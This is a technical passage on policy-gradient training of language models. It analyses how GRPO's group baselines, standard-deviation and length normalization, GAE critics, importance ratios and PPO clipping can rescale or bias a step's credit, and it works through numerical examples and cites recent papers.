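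Zhu and colleagues also saw performance decline after hundreds of updates on failures alone. Training on successes as well, at a tenth of the weight, avoided the decline and gave the best Pass@256 on AIME 2025, 56.7%. This weighting is equivalent to a baseline of about 0.91 and a 10% higher learning rate. The result is further evidence that penalties on failed answers need not harm the average update, and that small changes to the baseline can change the outcome of a long training run.

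### Separating interference from bias

An experiment to separate the two would start from fixed parameters and use three independent sets of answers to the same question. One would estimate the true gradient from the first set, which should be very large, using plain REINFORCE without clipping or rescaling. One would then apply the usual training recipe to many separate groups from the second set, restoring the parameters each time, and average the resulting changes. Finally, one would measure how a small step in each direction changes the likelihood of correct answers from the third set, which neither calculation had used, and check the success rate with fresh samples.

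| True gradient | Average of the usual updates | Single updates | Likely cause of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the answer | Lowers it | Mostly lower it | Interference or competition, even without estimation error |
| Raises the answer | Lowers it | Mostly lower it | Bias in the training recipe |
| Raises the answer | Raises it | Sometimes lower it | Noise, including chance overlap within a group |

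Deng, Ren and colleagues restored the parameters for each question but used only one group of eight answers per question, so their results cannot distinguish these rows. The exact gradient could be computed on a small task with few enough answers to list. Running that task once with a network and once with a separate logit for every token at every prefix would then distinguish interference from competition. With separate logits, updates at one prefix cannot affect another, so any correct answer that still loses likelihood under the exact gradient must be losing it to other tokens at its own prefixes.

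## Baselines and normalization: which ones bias the credit

Training code for language models rarely uses the plain weight $R-b$. It may subtract a group mean, divide by a standard deviation or an answer length, or use a critic's prediction in place of the reward. Checking whether a factor depends on the step other than through the reward identifies most of the choices that bias the step's credit.

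Suppose it does not, and suppose the model samples a group of $N$ answers to a prompt. The weight of each answer then depends only on its own reward and on the rewards of the other answers, which the model sampled independently. Let $f(r)$ be the average weight of an answer with reward $r$. If rewards are 0 or 1, then $f$ has only two values, and a straight line passes through any two points:

$$f(R)=f(0)+\left(f(1)-f(0)\right)R$$

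The constant $f(0)$ acts as a baseline and cancels, so the average update is $\left(f(1)-f(0)\right)\nabla_\theta J$. It points along the true gradient for that prompt as long as right answers have a higher average weight than wrong ones. Every step's expected credit then keeps its sign, and only the scale changes.

### A group mean that includes the answer itself

GRPO's baseline for an answer is the mean reward of the whole group, so one part in $N$ of the baseline is the answer's own reward. Subtracting it removes the same fraction of the credit. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the exact relation. If $\bar R$ is the mean of the whole group and $b_i$ is the mean of the other $N-1$ answers, then

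$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{N-1}{N}\left(R_i-b_i\right)$$

This holds for every answer in every group, whatever the rewards. Including the answer itself in the baseline therefore multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/N$, which is $7/8$ for eight answers, and leaves its direction unchanged. In the running example, the average credit of G falls from $0.15$ to about $0.131$, and that of B rises from $-0.15$ to about $-0.131$.

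The order-$1/N$ bias that Li and colleagues attribute to the group mean thus only rescales the gradient. A developer can remove it by leaving each answer out of its own baseline or, for groups of eight, by multiplying the learning rate by $8/7$. The bias changes the balance between prompts only if group sizes differ. A prompt with two answers keeps half of its gradient, while a prompt with sixteen keeps $15/16$.

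### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the result a "question-level difficulty bias" in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Questions that the model almost always or almost never solves have a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives them more weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits the division.

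With binary rewards, the division does not change the sign of any step's credit on a given prompt. Bay and Yearick prove that the update from a group with $k$ right answers is exactly

$$\hat g=\sigma\left(\bar S_+-\bar S_-\right),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(N-k)}}{N}$$

where $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are the average score functions of the right and wrong answers, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor would be $\sigma^2$. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update under either rule.

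As shown earlier, the expected values of $\bar S_+$ and $\bar S_-$ are $\nabla J/J$ and $-\nabla J/(1-J)$, so for any mixed group the expected difference is $\nabla J/(J(1-J))$. The average GRPO update for a prompt is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{J(1-J)}\,\nabla_\theta J$$

The multiplier is always positive, but it varies with the success rate. The table compares its values with those obtained without division. The values are symmetric around a success rate of one half.

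| Success rate | No division, 8 answers | Division, 8 answers | Division, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

The reweighting is mild for small groups. With eight answers per prompt, the gradient of a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time counts 1.3 times as much as that of a prompt it solves half the time. With a very large group, it counts 2.3 times as much.

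*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the weights that dividing by the standard deviation produces in large groups, which are $\sqrt{(1-J)/J}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{J/(1-J)}$ for a wrong one. At a success rate $J$ of 90%, these are $+0.33$ and $-3$, so a good step loses nine times as much credit in a failed answer as it gains in a successful one. But successes are nine times as common, so a step with no effect on the outcome gets zero credit on average, and a helpful step still gets positive credit.

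Reweighting can matter when several prompts share parameters. Suppose a habit, such as trying small cases first, helps on a prompt with a 5% success rate and hurts on one with a 50% success rate. Strengthening the habit by one unit raises the first rate by $0.010$ and lowers the second by $0.012$, so following the gradient of the average success rate would weaken it. GRPO with eight answers per prompt weights the two prompts by $2.47$ and $1.86$, and it strengthens the habit because $2.47\times0.010$ exceeds $1.86\times0.012$. More samples per update would not reverse this, so GRPO is biased relative to the average success rate. The bias concerns how much each prompt counts, not which steps in an answer were good.

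Bay and Yearick explain that in the limit of large groups, GRPO follows the gradient of a different objective, the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{J}$ over prompts, where $J$ is the success rate on a prompt. They estimated the size of the shift on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems for which Llama-3.1-8B's success rate was measured over 64 attempts each. In that limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total gradient without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with eight answers per prompt, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

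The simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts one parameter of its own and ran for 150 steps. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without it. Part of that gap may come from step size, since division at least doubles the size of the updates on every prompt at the same learning rate.

### Normalization as an adaptive step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which they interpret as setting a separate step size for each prompt. The usable step size depends on how quickly the gradient changes (the curvature), which differs between prompts. For a simplified policy, they prove that a prompt's curvature is at most a constant times the variance of its reward, $J(1-J)$, so steps can be longer on prompts with low variance.

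On its own, this bound would suggest dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation. But the curvature can rise as the parameters move, so Ge and colleagues also bound the curvature over a neighbourhood whose radius is proportional to the standard deviation. That bound is proportional to the standard deviation, which matches GRPO's rule of dividing by the standard deviation.

The convergence guarantee for GRPO is tighter than the one for REINFORCE when the standard deviation of the reward, averaged over prompts and updates, is below 0.4. A single prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 if the model solves it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The proof assumes exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and gradients at right angles for different prompts. In training, the gradients began close to right angles but became increasingly aligned or opposed. The theorem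 compares guaranteed convergence rates, and the actual rates may differ.

Ge and colleagues tested the idea by comparing GRPO's division with no division and with division by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. Batch-wide division changes the overall scale but not the balance between prompts, so including it helps separate the two effects. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three methods performed alike for about 100 updates. By update 300, training accuracy with GRPO's division was about 3 percentage points higher than with no division on easy problems and about 7 points higher on hard ones. The lead later narrowed but did not disappear.

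With the 7B model, GRPO's rule again did best on a harder training set, though this was a single run. On a set the model had already mostly solved, the three methods were within one standard deviation of each other over three runs. This fits the theory, because few prompts still produced any gradient, and those that did had similar success rates.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a question's rewards can be described as either a difficulty bias or an adaptive step size. Whether it helps depends on whether faster progress on some questions is worth following a different objective. Ge and colleagues also propose a way to avoid this tradeoff by sampling questions with probability proportional to their standard deviation and then dividing by it. A question with half the standard deviation appears half as often but counts twice as much, so the average update again follows the gradient of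 the average success rate. On the mostly solved set, this method stayed slightly ahead of the version without division.

### Lucky guesses and "spurious" advantages

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, raise another objection to the group's statistics. A model can guess the right option on a multiple-choice question, and GRPO gives that answer the same weight as one reached by reasoning. In a group of sixteen with a single right answer, that answer's weight is $\sqrt{15}\approx3.87$. They call the part of the signal that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage" and argue that it pushes the model towards guessing.

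The same calculation applies to lucky guesses, which are bad steps in successful attempts. Suppose that on a four-option question the model reasons half the time and is then right 60% of the time, and otherwise guesses and is right 25% of the time. Its overall success rate is 42.5%, so guessing has an advantage of $0.25 - 0.425 = -0.175$. GRPO multiplies this advantage by a positive number, so training makes guessing rarer on average, even though some lucky guesses get a large weight. Guessing would become more common only if the model's reasoning were right less than 25% of the time, and in that case the exact gradient would favour guessing too.

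The remedy that Wang, Basu and colleagues propose, SignBalance, does not separate guesses from reasoning either. It gives every right answer a constant weight $c$ and every wrong answer the weight $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers in the group. The update from a group is then

$$\hat g=c\,\frac{n^+}{N}\left(\bar S_+-\bar S_-\right)$$

SignBalance's update has the same direction as GRPO's update from the same group and differs only in how much each group counts. With sixteen answers per group, GRPO gives a group with one success and a group with fifteen successes the same factor, $0.24$. SignBalance gives the second group fifteen times as much weight as the first, so it shifts training away from prompts that the model rarely solves.

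Such a shift may still be useful. Wang, Basu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 mathematics problems and compared methods on eight benchmarks, four of which have a small set of possible answers. SignBalance averaged 36.61 and GRPO 34.24. However, DAPO averaged 36.27 and equalled or beat SignBalance on three of the four benchmarks with small answer sets. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that keeps the division by the standard deviation but, among other changes, replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. The gains therefore do not show that GRPO's weights were training the model to guess.

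### Rewards with more than two values

The argument relies on a straight line through two points, so it fails when rewards can take more than two values, as with the share of tests a program passes. Dividing by the standard deviation can then change the direction of the update, because a large reward raises the standard deviation and so reduces its own weight.

The effect is strongest in a group of two. After division by the standard deviation, the better answer always has a weight of $+1$ and the worse one $-1$, however far apart their rewards are. Suppose the model chooses equally often between two approaches to a programming task. The steady approach always passes half of the tests. The fragile one passes 60% of the tests in 60% of attempts and none in the rest, for an average of 36%. The steady approach has an advantage of $+0.07$, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with the fragile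 one, so its average credit is $-0.1$. The distortion usually shrinks in larger groups, because a single answer has less influence on the standard deviation.

Adding a small bonus to the correctness reward can cause the same problem in groups of a more usual size. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong or every answer is right. The answers then differ only in side rewards, such as those for brevity or format, and the division scales those small differences up to full-sized weights. Wrong answers can receive positive weight just for being short. To avoid this, *EFRame* uses binary rewards where possible.

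Suppose a careful step leads to success 3% of the time, while an equally likely careless one leads to success 1% of the time but always earns a brevity bonus of 0.01. The average rewards are 0.03 and 0.02, so the careful step has a positive advantage. But 85% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and in those groups the bonus alone determines the weights. The average push on the careful step's logit is about $-0.38$, while the true gradient is $+0.0025$, so the good step loses probability on average, and collecting more groups of eight would not help. Without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the push would be $7/8$ of the true gradient.

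### Dividing by the length of the answer

The original form of GRPO also divides the update from each answer by the answer's number of tokens, $T$, which caused the bias in the *PORTool* theorem. This factor fails the test even with binary rewards, because a step influences how long the answer becomes. The average weight on a step is now

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-b}{T}\;\middle|\;s,a\right]$$

Suppose a model can choose between two steps at the same prefix, each leading to success half the time, and the baseline is 0.5. After the first step, correct answers have 10 tokens and wrong answers have 100. After the second, the lengths are reversed.

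| Tokens when right | Tokens when wrong | Advantage | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | $0.5\times0.5/10-0.5\times0.5/100=+0.0225$ |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | $0.5\times0.5/100-0.5\times0.5/10=-0.0225$ |

Neither step changes the chance of success, yet training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. This difference does not cancel between the choices or shrink with more data. If the baseline stayed fixed, the update would follow the exact gradient of the average of $(R-b)/T$, an objective that penalizes a long failure less than a short one.

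Dividing by length also makes a badly fitting baseline harmful. Suppose the model has made a mistake and now has a 10% chance of success, whether it stops at 100 total tokens or continues to 1,000. With the prompt-level baseline of 0.5, plain REINFORCE gives both choices an average weight of $-0.4$, so their effects cancel. After division by length, the average weights are $-0.004$ for stopping and $-0.0004$ for continuing, so training favours continuing. From a prefix with a 90% chance of success, the weights are positive instead, and training favours stopping.

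Liu and colleagues predicted this pattern, in which training favors shorter answers when they are right and longer ones when they are wrong. They argued that it may explain part of the growth in answer length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning. Dr. GRPO replaces $T$ with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, so every token in the batch has the same scale.

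To measure the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods while rewards were rising. When the improvement slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was similar. A comparison on a Llama-3.2-3B model with extra mathematical pretraining gave similar results. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, so these runs do not isolate the effect of dividing by length, but shorter wrong answers are what we would expect from removing that division.

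*RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides weaker evidence. It compares two versions of a related fine-tuning method, and the version that learned from both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than the one that learned only from right answers. But learning from wrong answers changes more than the length factor.

Length bias does not explain every difference between learning from successes and learning from failures. In *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained only on right answers or only on wrong ones showed the same performance trends with and without Dr. GRPO's correction.

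The problem also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found that all five divided by answer length, although PPO's published objective does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length.

Dividing by length also complicates what GRPO optimizes. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that GRPO's average update need not be the gradient of any fixed objective, even with fresh samples. With binary rewards and no length factor, each prompt's update is the gradient of its success rate multiplied by a positive function of that rate, so a fixed objective exists. With the length factor, the baseline no longer cancels, and the implied objective shifts whenever the success rate changes.

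### Baselines that depend on the sampled step

Suppose a baseline depends on the very token it is used to judge, and let $b(s,a)$ be its average value after step $a$. The average update at prefix $s$ then contains the extra term

$$-\sum_a b(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

which is generally not zero. In the worst case, the baseline is a perfect prediction of the reward after the step, so that $b(s,a)=Q(s,a)$. The average weight on every step is then zero. In the running example, such a baseline is 0.4 after G and 0.1 after B. A success that began with G has a weight of $+0.6$ and a failure $-0.4$, which average to zero because 40% of these attempts succeed. The averages for B are zero too. Each attempt still changes the model, but the changes have no average direction, and training cannot learn that G is better.

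An off-by-one indexing error in the code is enough to bias the credit. A critic's prediction is a valid baseline for a token when it is based only on the prefix before that token. If the code uses the prediction from just after the token, the baseline already includes the token's effect. A more accurate critic would make the bias worse, because subtracting its prediction would remove more of the token's credit.

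Information from later in the answer can do the same. Suppose opening G always leads the model to check its algebra, opening B never does, and checking is the only reason G succeeds more often. To reduce noise, a developer might split the answers into those with a check and those without, then subtract each group's average reward from the rewards in that group. This would remove all of G's credit. Comparing each answer only with others of similar length carries the same risk if a step affects both the outcome and the length.

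GRPO's group mean biases the credit slightly because it includes the answer's own reward. In a group of one, the mean would equal that reward, leaving the answer with no credit.

In principle, one can use a baseline that depends on the step and add the missing term back. This requires a baseline value and a probability for every token the model could have chosen.

### Critics that replace later rewards

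PPO usually computes its weights by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which mixes a critic's predictions with the actual reward. As Shen and colleagues explain, GAE adds up the one-step estimates $\delta$ (the critic's change in prediction across a step, plus any reward there) from the current token to the end, and shrinks each one by a further factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (A separate discount factor, set to 1 here, can shrink them too.) If the only reward comes at the end and $n$ tokens remain, including the current one, the sum rearranges to

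$$\hat A_t=-V_\phi(s_t)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{l-1}V_\phi(s_{t+l})+\lambda^{n-1}R$$

Errors in the first term do not bias the gradient because it is an ordinary baseline, but errors in the sum's predictions can because they replace part of the reward. At $\lambda=1$ the sum disappears and the weight is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$. At $\lambda=0$ the weight depends entirely on the critic, except at the last token.

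Even when $\lambda$ is close to 1, the critic can largely determine the updates for early tokens in a long answer. With $\lambda=0.95$, the actual reward has a coefficient of only $0.006$ for a token that has 100 tokens left, counting itself. The critic's predictions at the next 14 positions carry just over half of the total weight. The outcome then affects the updates for these early tokens almost entirely through what the critic has learned from other attempts.

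The earlier critic is right about the prompt and G but predicts a success rate of 0.5 after B instead of 0.1. If its predictions become correct after $m$ tokens, the error in B's average credit is $0.4\,(1-0.95^m)$. The true advantages of G and B differ by 0.3, so the update favours the worse opening when the error exceeds 0.3. This happens if the critic stays wrong for 28 tokens or more, and sampling more answers with the same critic would not change it. If the predictions became correct within ten tokens, the error would be at most 0.16, and G would still gain.

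Applying GAE to larger units makes the advantage estimate depend less on the critic. *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to pursue goals in conversations of 10 to 20 turns and treats each turn as one step. It also uses $\lambda=0.95$, but in a 20-turn conversation the final reward still has a coefficient of about $0.38$ in the first turn's advantage, before any discounting.

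The same paper argues for PPO over GRPO on the grounds that a group baseline fits individual turns badly and so adds variance, while PPO's baseline depends only on the state and leaves the gradient's target unchanged. The paper is right to treat the poor fit as noise, but its point about PPO covers only the critic's role as a baseline. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic's errors can also change the target, by an amount that depends on how accurate critics are in language-model training.

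## Importance ratios and clipping: how they change a token's credit

A step's expected credit equals its advantage only if the answers come from the current policy. PPO and GRPO make several updates with each batch of sampled answers, so from the second update onwards the answers come from an older policy. To correct for this, both methods multiply each token's weight by an importance ratio, and they drop a token from the update when its ratio has moved too far from 1. Dropping tokens can make the average credit of a good step negative.

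### Why training uses older answers

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced PPO to use each sample for more than one update. Standard policy-gradient methods discard a sample after one update. Repeating their update on the same data often changed the policy so much that it became far worse.

Generating answers takes the most time when training language models. A model writes one token at a time, so the time a batch takes depends on its longest answers. Extra hardware does little to shorten that time, but it does allow larger batches, which developers split into smaller ones and use for one update each. *DAPO* (2025), for example, samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and makes 16 updates from them, so the last update uses answers from a policy that is 15 updates old. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training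 for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that memory limits can force the same split. Asynchronous systems go further and generate new answers while training continues, so machines don't have to wait for the slowest answer in a batch.

Let $\mu$ be the policy that sampled the answers and $\pi_\theta$ the policy being updated. The importance ratio of a token is

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

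If the older policy picks a step twice as often as the current policy would, the data contains that step twice as often as it should, and a ratio of 0.5 corrects this by halving the weight of each appearance. This correction is exact for a single choice. In the earlier example, the sampler picked opening G 60% of the time instead of 50%. Multiplying the weights by $0.5/0.6\approx0.83$ for G and $0.5/0.4=1.25$ for B restores the true gradient of $0.075$ with any baseline.

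### One ratio for each token

An answer consists of many choices, and the exact correction for a whole answer is the product of all its ratios:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t$$

This product varies too much to be useful. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a typical token's probability changes by about 1%. Over 10,000 tokens, the logarithm of the product then has a standard deviation of 1, and the middle 95% of answers have products that differ by a factor of up to 50. If typical probabilities change by 3%, the factor exceeds 100,000, and a few answers dominate the update.

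PPO-style objectives therefore multiply each token's score function by that token's own ratio and leave out the others. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, explain why this can still work. They write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small if the two policies are close, and expand the product:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

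The approximation drops every term that multiplies two or more of the $\delta$s together. Multiplying the right-hand side by the reward and taking the gradient gives

$$R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

which is REINFORCE with one ratio per token. Zheng and colleagues accordingly call the token-level objective a first-order approximation to the expected reward of whole answers. When the two policies are identical, every $\delta_t$ is zero and the two gradients are equal.

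The approximation's accuracy depends on the answer's length as well as the size of each change. For two tokens with ratios of 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the approximation gives 1.40. For 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real ratios lie on both sides of 1, so the gap is usually much smaller than in the second case.

### What the missing ratios would have corrected

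For any one token, the exact product has three parts:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{T}\rho_j=\Big(\prod_{j<t}\rho_j\Big)\;\rho_t\;\Big(\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)$$

The ratios before token $t$ correct for how often the current policy would reach this prefix. The ratios after it correct for how the current policy would continue. Without them, the average update from prefix $s$, once the older policy has reached it, is

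$$\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\left(Q_\mu(s,a)-b\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $Q_\mu(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the model takes step $a$ and the older policy writes the rest. The baseline still cancels, but the step's credit now depends on how well the older policy would continue from it.

The token-level objective can give a step credit of the wrong sign even without clipping. Suppose opening G leads to success 40% of the time. After opening B, the model chooses equally often between two methods, one of which works 60% of the time and the other 16%, so B succeeds 38% of the time. The first updates on a batch raise the probability of the better method from 0.5 to 0.6, so B now succeeds 42.4% of the time, more often than G. If the two openings are still equally likely, the true gradient on G's logit is $-0.006$, but the token-level objective still uses 38% for B and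 gives $+0.005$. The error disappears with the next batch because the new policy generates the continuations.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive the exact error of the token-level objective and then bound it. They measure how far the policy has moved at a prefix by the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the token probabilities. In the example just given, the total variation at the choice of method is 0.1. If $D$ is the largest total variation at any prefix and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted improvement is at most

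$$2\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

For an answer of 10,000 tokens, keeping this below 0.1 requires $D$ to be less than about $0.00002$. That figure assumes the worst case, in which every prefix moves by the maximum. A second bound, which Qi and colleagues describe as tighter for long answers, is four times the total variation summed along an average answer.

### Stale answers and mismatched software

Zheng and colleagues trace the gap between the two policies to two causes by splitting the ratio into two factors:

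$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\times\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Both $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are probabilities under the parameters that the model had when it wrote the answers. The software that generated the text computes $\mu$, and the software that trains the model computes $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

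The second factor measures staleness, the change in the parameters since sampling. Song and colleagues show that, under smoothness conditions, the bias from staleness is at most proportional to the learning rate times the number of updates since the last synchronization. The bound grows with each update and returns to zero when the sampler receives the new parameters. It limits the size of the bias but not its direction. In their experiments on two small Llama models, the largest learning rate that avoided collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the interval between synchronizations.

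The first factor differs from 1 because the two programs do the same computation in different ways to save time, so rounding gives slightly different probabilities. The mismatch is worse in *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only a few of their sub-networks for each token, because a small rounding difference can change which ones they use.

Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on mathematics problems. They generated answers with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit numbers, which makes the mismatch unusually large. When they made only one update per batch, so that no answer was stale, REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline and the ratio correction was the most stable method they tried and scored highest. Without the correction, training collapsed quickly. When they kept the correction but divided each answer's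 update by its length, training was stable but scores were lower, as one would expect if dividing by length biases the credit without destabilizing the policy.

The staleness part of the correction seems to matter less when batches are small. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. With two updates per batch, setting the multiplier $\rho_t$ to 1 while keeping the clipping rule barely affected stability and only slightly slowed improvement. They acknowledge that this biases the gradient but note that the clipped objective is already biased.

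### The clipping rule

Let $w$ be the weight of the answer, such as $R-b$, and let $\epsilon$ be the clipping limit, often 0.2. For each token, PPO and GRPO maximize

$$\min\left(\rho_t\,w,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,w\right)$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and a ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. Whenever the minimum is the clipped term, the expression no longer depends on the parameters, so its gradient is zero. Otherwise the gradient is $\rho_t\,w$ times the score function, as if there were no clipping.

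| Weight | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio within the limits | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Full gradient | Full gradient | Zero |
| Negative | Zero | Full gradient | Full gradient |

With a positive weight and a ratio of 1.3, the two terms are $1.3w$ and $1.2w$. The second is smaller, so the gradient is zero. With a negative weight and the same ratio, $1.3w$ is smaller because it is more negative, so the token keeps its full gradient. The same comparison at a ratio of 0.7 gives the other two cases.

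Clipping removes a token's gradient when the update would move its ratio further past a limit, and keeps the gradient when the update would move the ratio back. Some short descriptions of PPO leave out this dependence on the sign of the advantage. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026), for instance, describes PPO as stopping a token's gradient once its ratio leaves the permitted range, but the table shows that this happens in only two of the four cases outside the range.

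GRPO gives every token of an answer the same starting weight but clips each token's importance ratio separately. An update from a successful answer may therefore raise the probability of some of its tokens and skip others.

On the first update after sampling, the parameters have not changed, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) observes that a developer can have clipping switched on without it ever taking effect. This happens when GRPO makes only one update per batch. If it makes 16, clipping can affect the last 15.

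The exception is code that takes the ratio's denominator directly from the software that generated the tokens. The ratios then start at values other than 1, and *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* points out that some tokens can be past the limit before the model has learned anything. A token whose ratio starts at 1.1 has half the usual room to rise and one and a half times the usual room to fall. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by using the full ratio to correct the weight but only the staleness factor to decide whether to drop a token.

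### How clipping reverses a good step's credit

In the running example, the older policy chose G and B equally often, and the clipping limit is 0.2, so ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 are within range. Suppose the first updates on the batch raise the probability of G to 0.625. The ratio is now $0.625/0.5=1.25$ for G and $0.375/0.5=0.75$ for B, so both are outside the range.

With a baseline of 0.25, successes have a weight of $+0.75$ and failures $-0.25$. G's ratio is above the clipping range, so clipping removes the successful attempts that began with G and keeps the failed ones. B's ratio is below the range, so clipping removes its failures and keeps its successes. The table gives the contributions to the average gradient on G's logit. Each is the share of attempts times the ratio, the weight, and the score function, which is now $0.375$ after G and $-0.625$ after B.

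| First step | Outcome | Share of attempts | Ratio | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | Success | 0.20 | 1.25 | +0.070 | 0 |
| G | Failure | 0.30 | 1.25 | −0.035 | −0.035 |
| B | Success | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| B | Failure | 0.45 | 0.75 | +0.053 | 0 |
| All | | 1.00 | | +0.070 | −0.053 |

Without clipping, the total is the true gradient, calculated earlier as $0.3\times0.625\times0.375\approx0.070$. With clipping, the average update lowers the probability of G, even though G is still four times as likely as B to lead to success. This error is bias, because averaging over more attempts from the same older policy would still give a negative value.

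With clipping, failed attempts here do penalize a good step on average. Without clipping, the failures together raise G's logit by $0.018$. Clipping removes the penalties on B, and the failures then lower G's logit by $0.035$. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo et al., 2025) splits the clipped gradient into two sums, one over tokens with positive weights and one over tokens with negative weights. The first sum contains only tokens with ratios below $1+\epsilon$, and the second only those with ratios above $1-\epsilon$. The earlier result that successes and failures push in the same direction requires both groups to cover every choice at a prefix, so it no longer holds once the two sums leave out different choices.

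With clipping, the baseline also no longer cancels. In this example, the clipped gradient is $-0.023$ with a baseline of 0, $-0.053$ with 0.25 and $-0.141$ with 1, while the unclipped gradient is $+0.070$ regardless of the baseline. Even with a baseline of 0, where failures have no weight, G loses probability because only B's successes still contribute to the gradient.

Once a step's importance ratio is past the upper limit, the attempts that include the step lower its probability unless they all succeed, no matter how good the step is. If a step succeeds 90% of the time, clipping would drop all of those successes from the update, and the 10% of attempts that fail would still lower the step's probability.

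But the effect of clipping depends on the direction in which a step's probability has moved since sampling, not on whether the step is good. If noise in the first updates had instead lowered G's probability to 0.375, clipping would remove the gradient from its failures and keep the gradient from its successes.

| Probability of G now | Without clipping | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | +0.070 | +0.123 |
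| 0.500 | +0.075 | +0.075 |
| 0.625 | +0.070 | −0.053 |

A good step whose importance ratio has fallen below the lower limit therefore gets more credit than it should. But good steps' ratios tend to rise, because updates inside the limits follow the steps' advantages, so they reach the upper limit more often than the lower one. Bad steps' ratios tend to fall and reach the lower limit more often, and clipping then pushes them back up.

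*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) gives a general form of this calculation, treating each whole output as one action. The clipped gradient equals the unclipped gradient minus the terms that clipping drops. In the example, the dropped terms add up to $+0.123$, which is more than the unclipped gradient of $0.070$, so the clipped gradient is negative: $0.070-0.123=-0.053$.

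If clipping had replaced the ratio with its limit but kept the token's gradient, the sign would not have reversed in this example. Using ratios of 1.2 for G and 0.8 for B in the first table gives an average gradient of $+0.071$. Several modified clipping rules keep the gradient in a similar way.

### The case for the pull back

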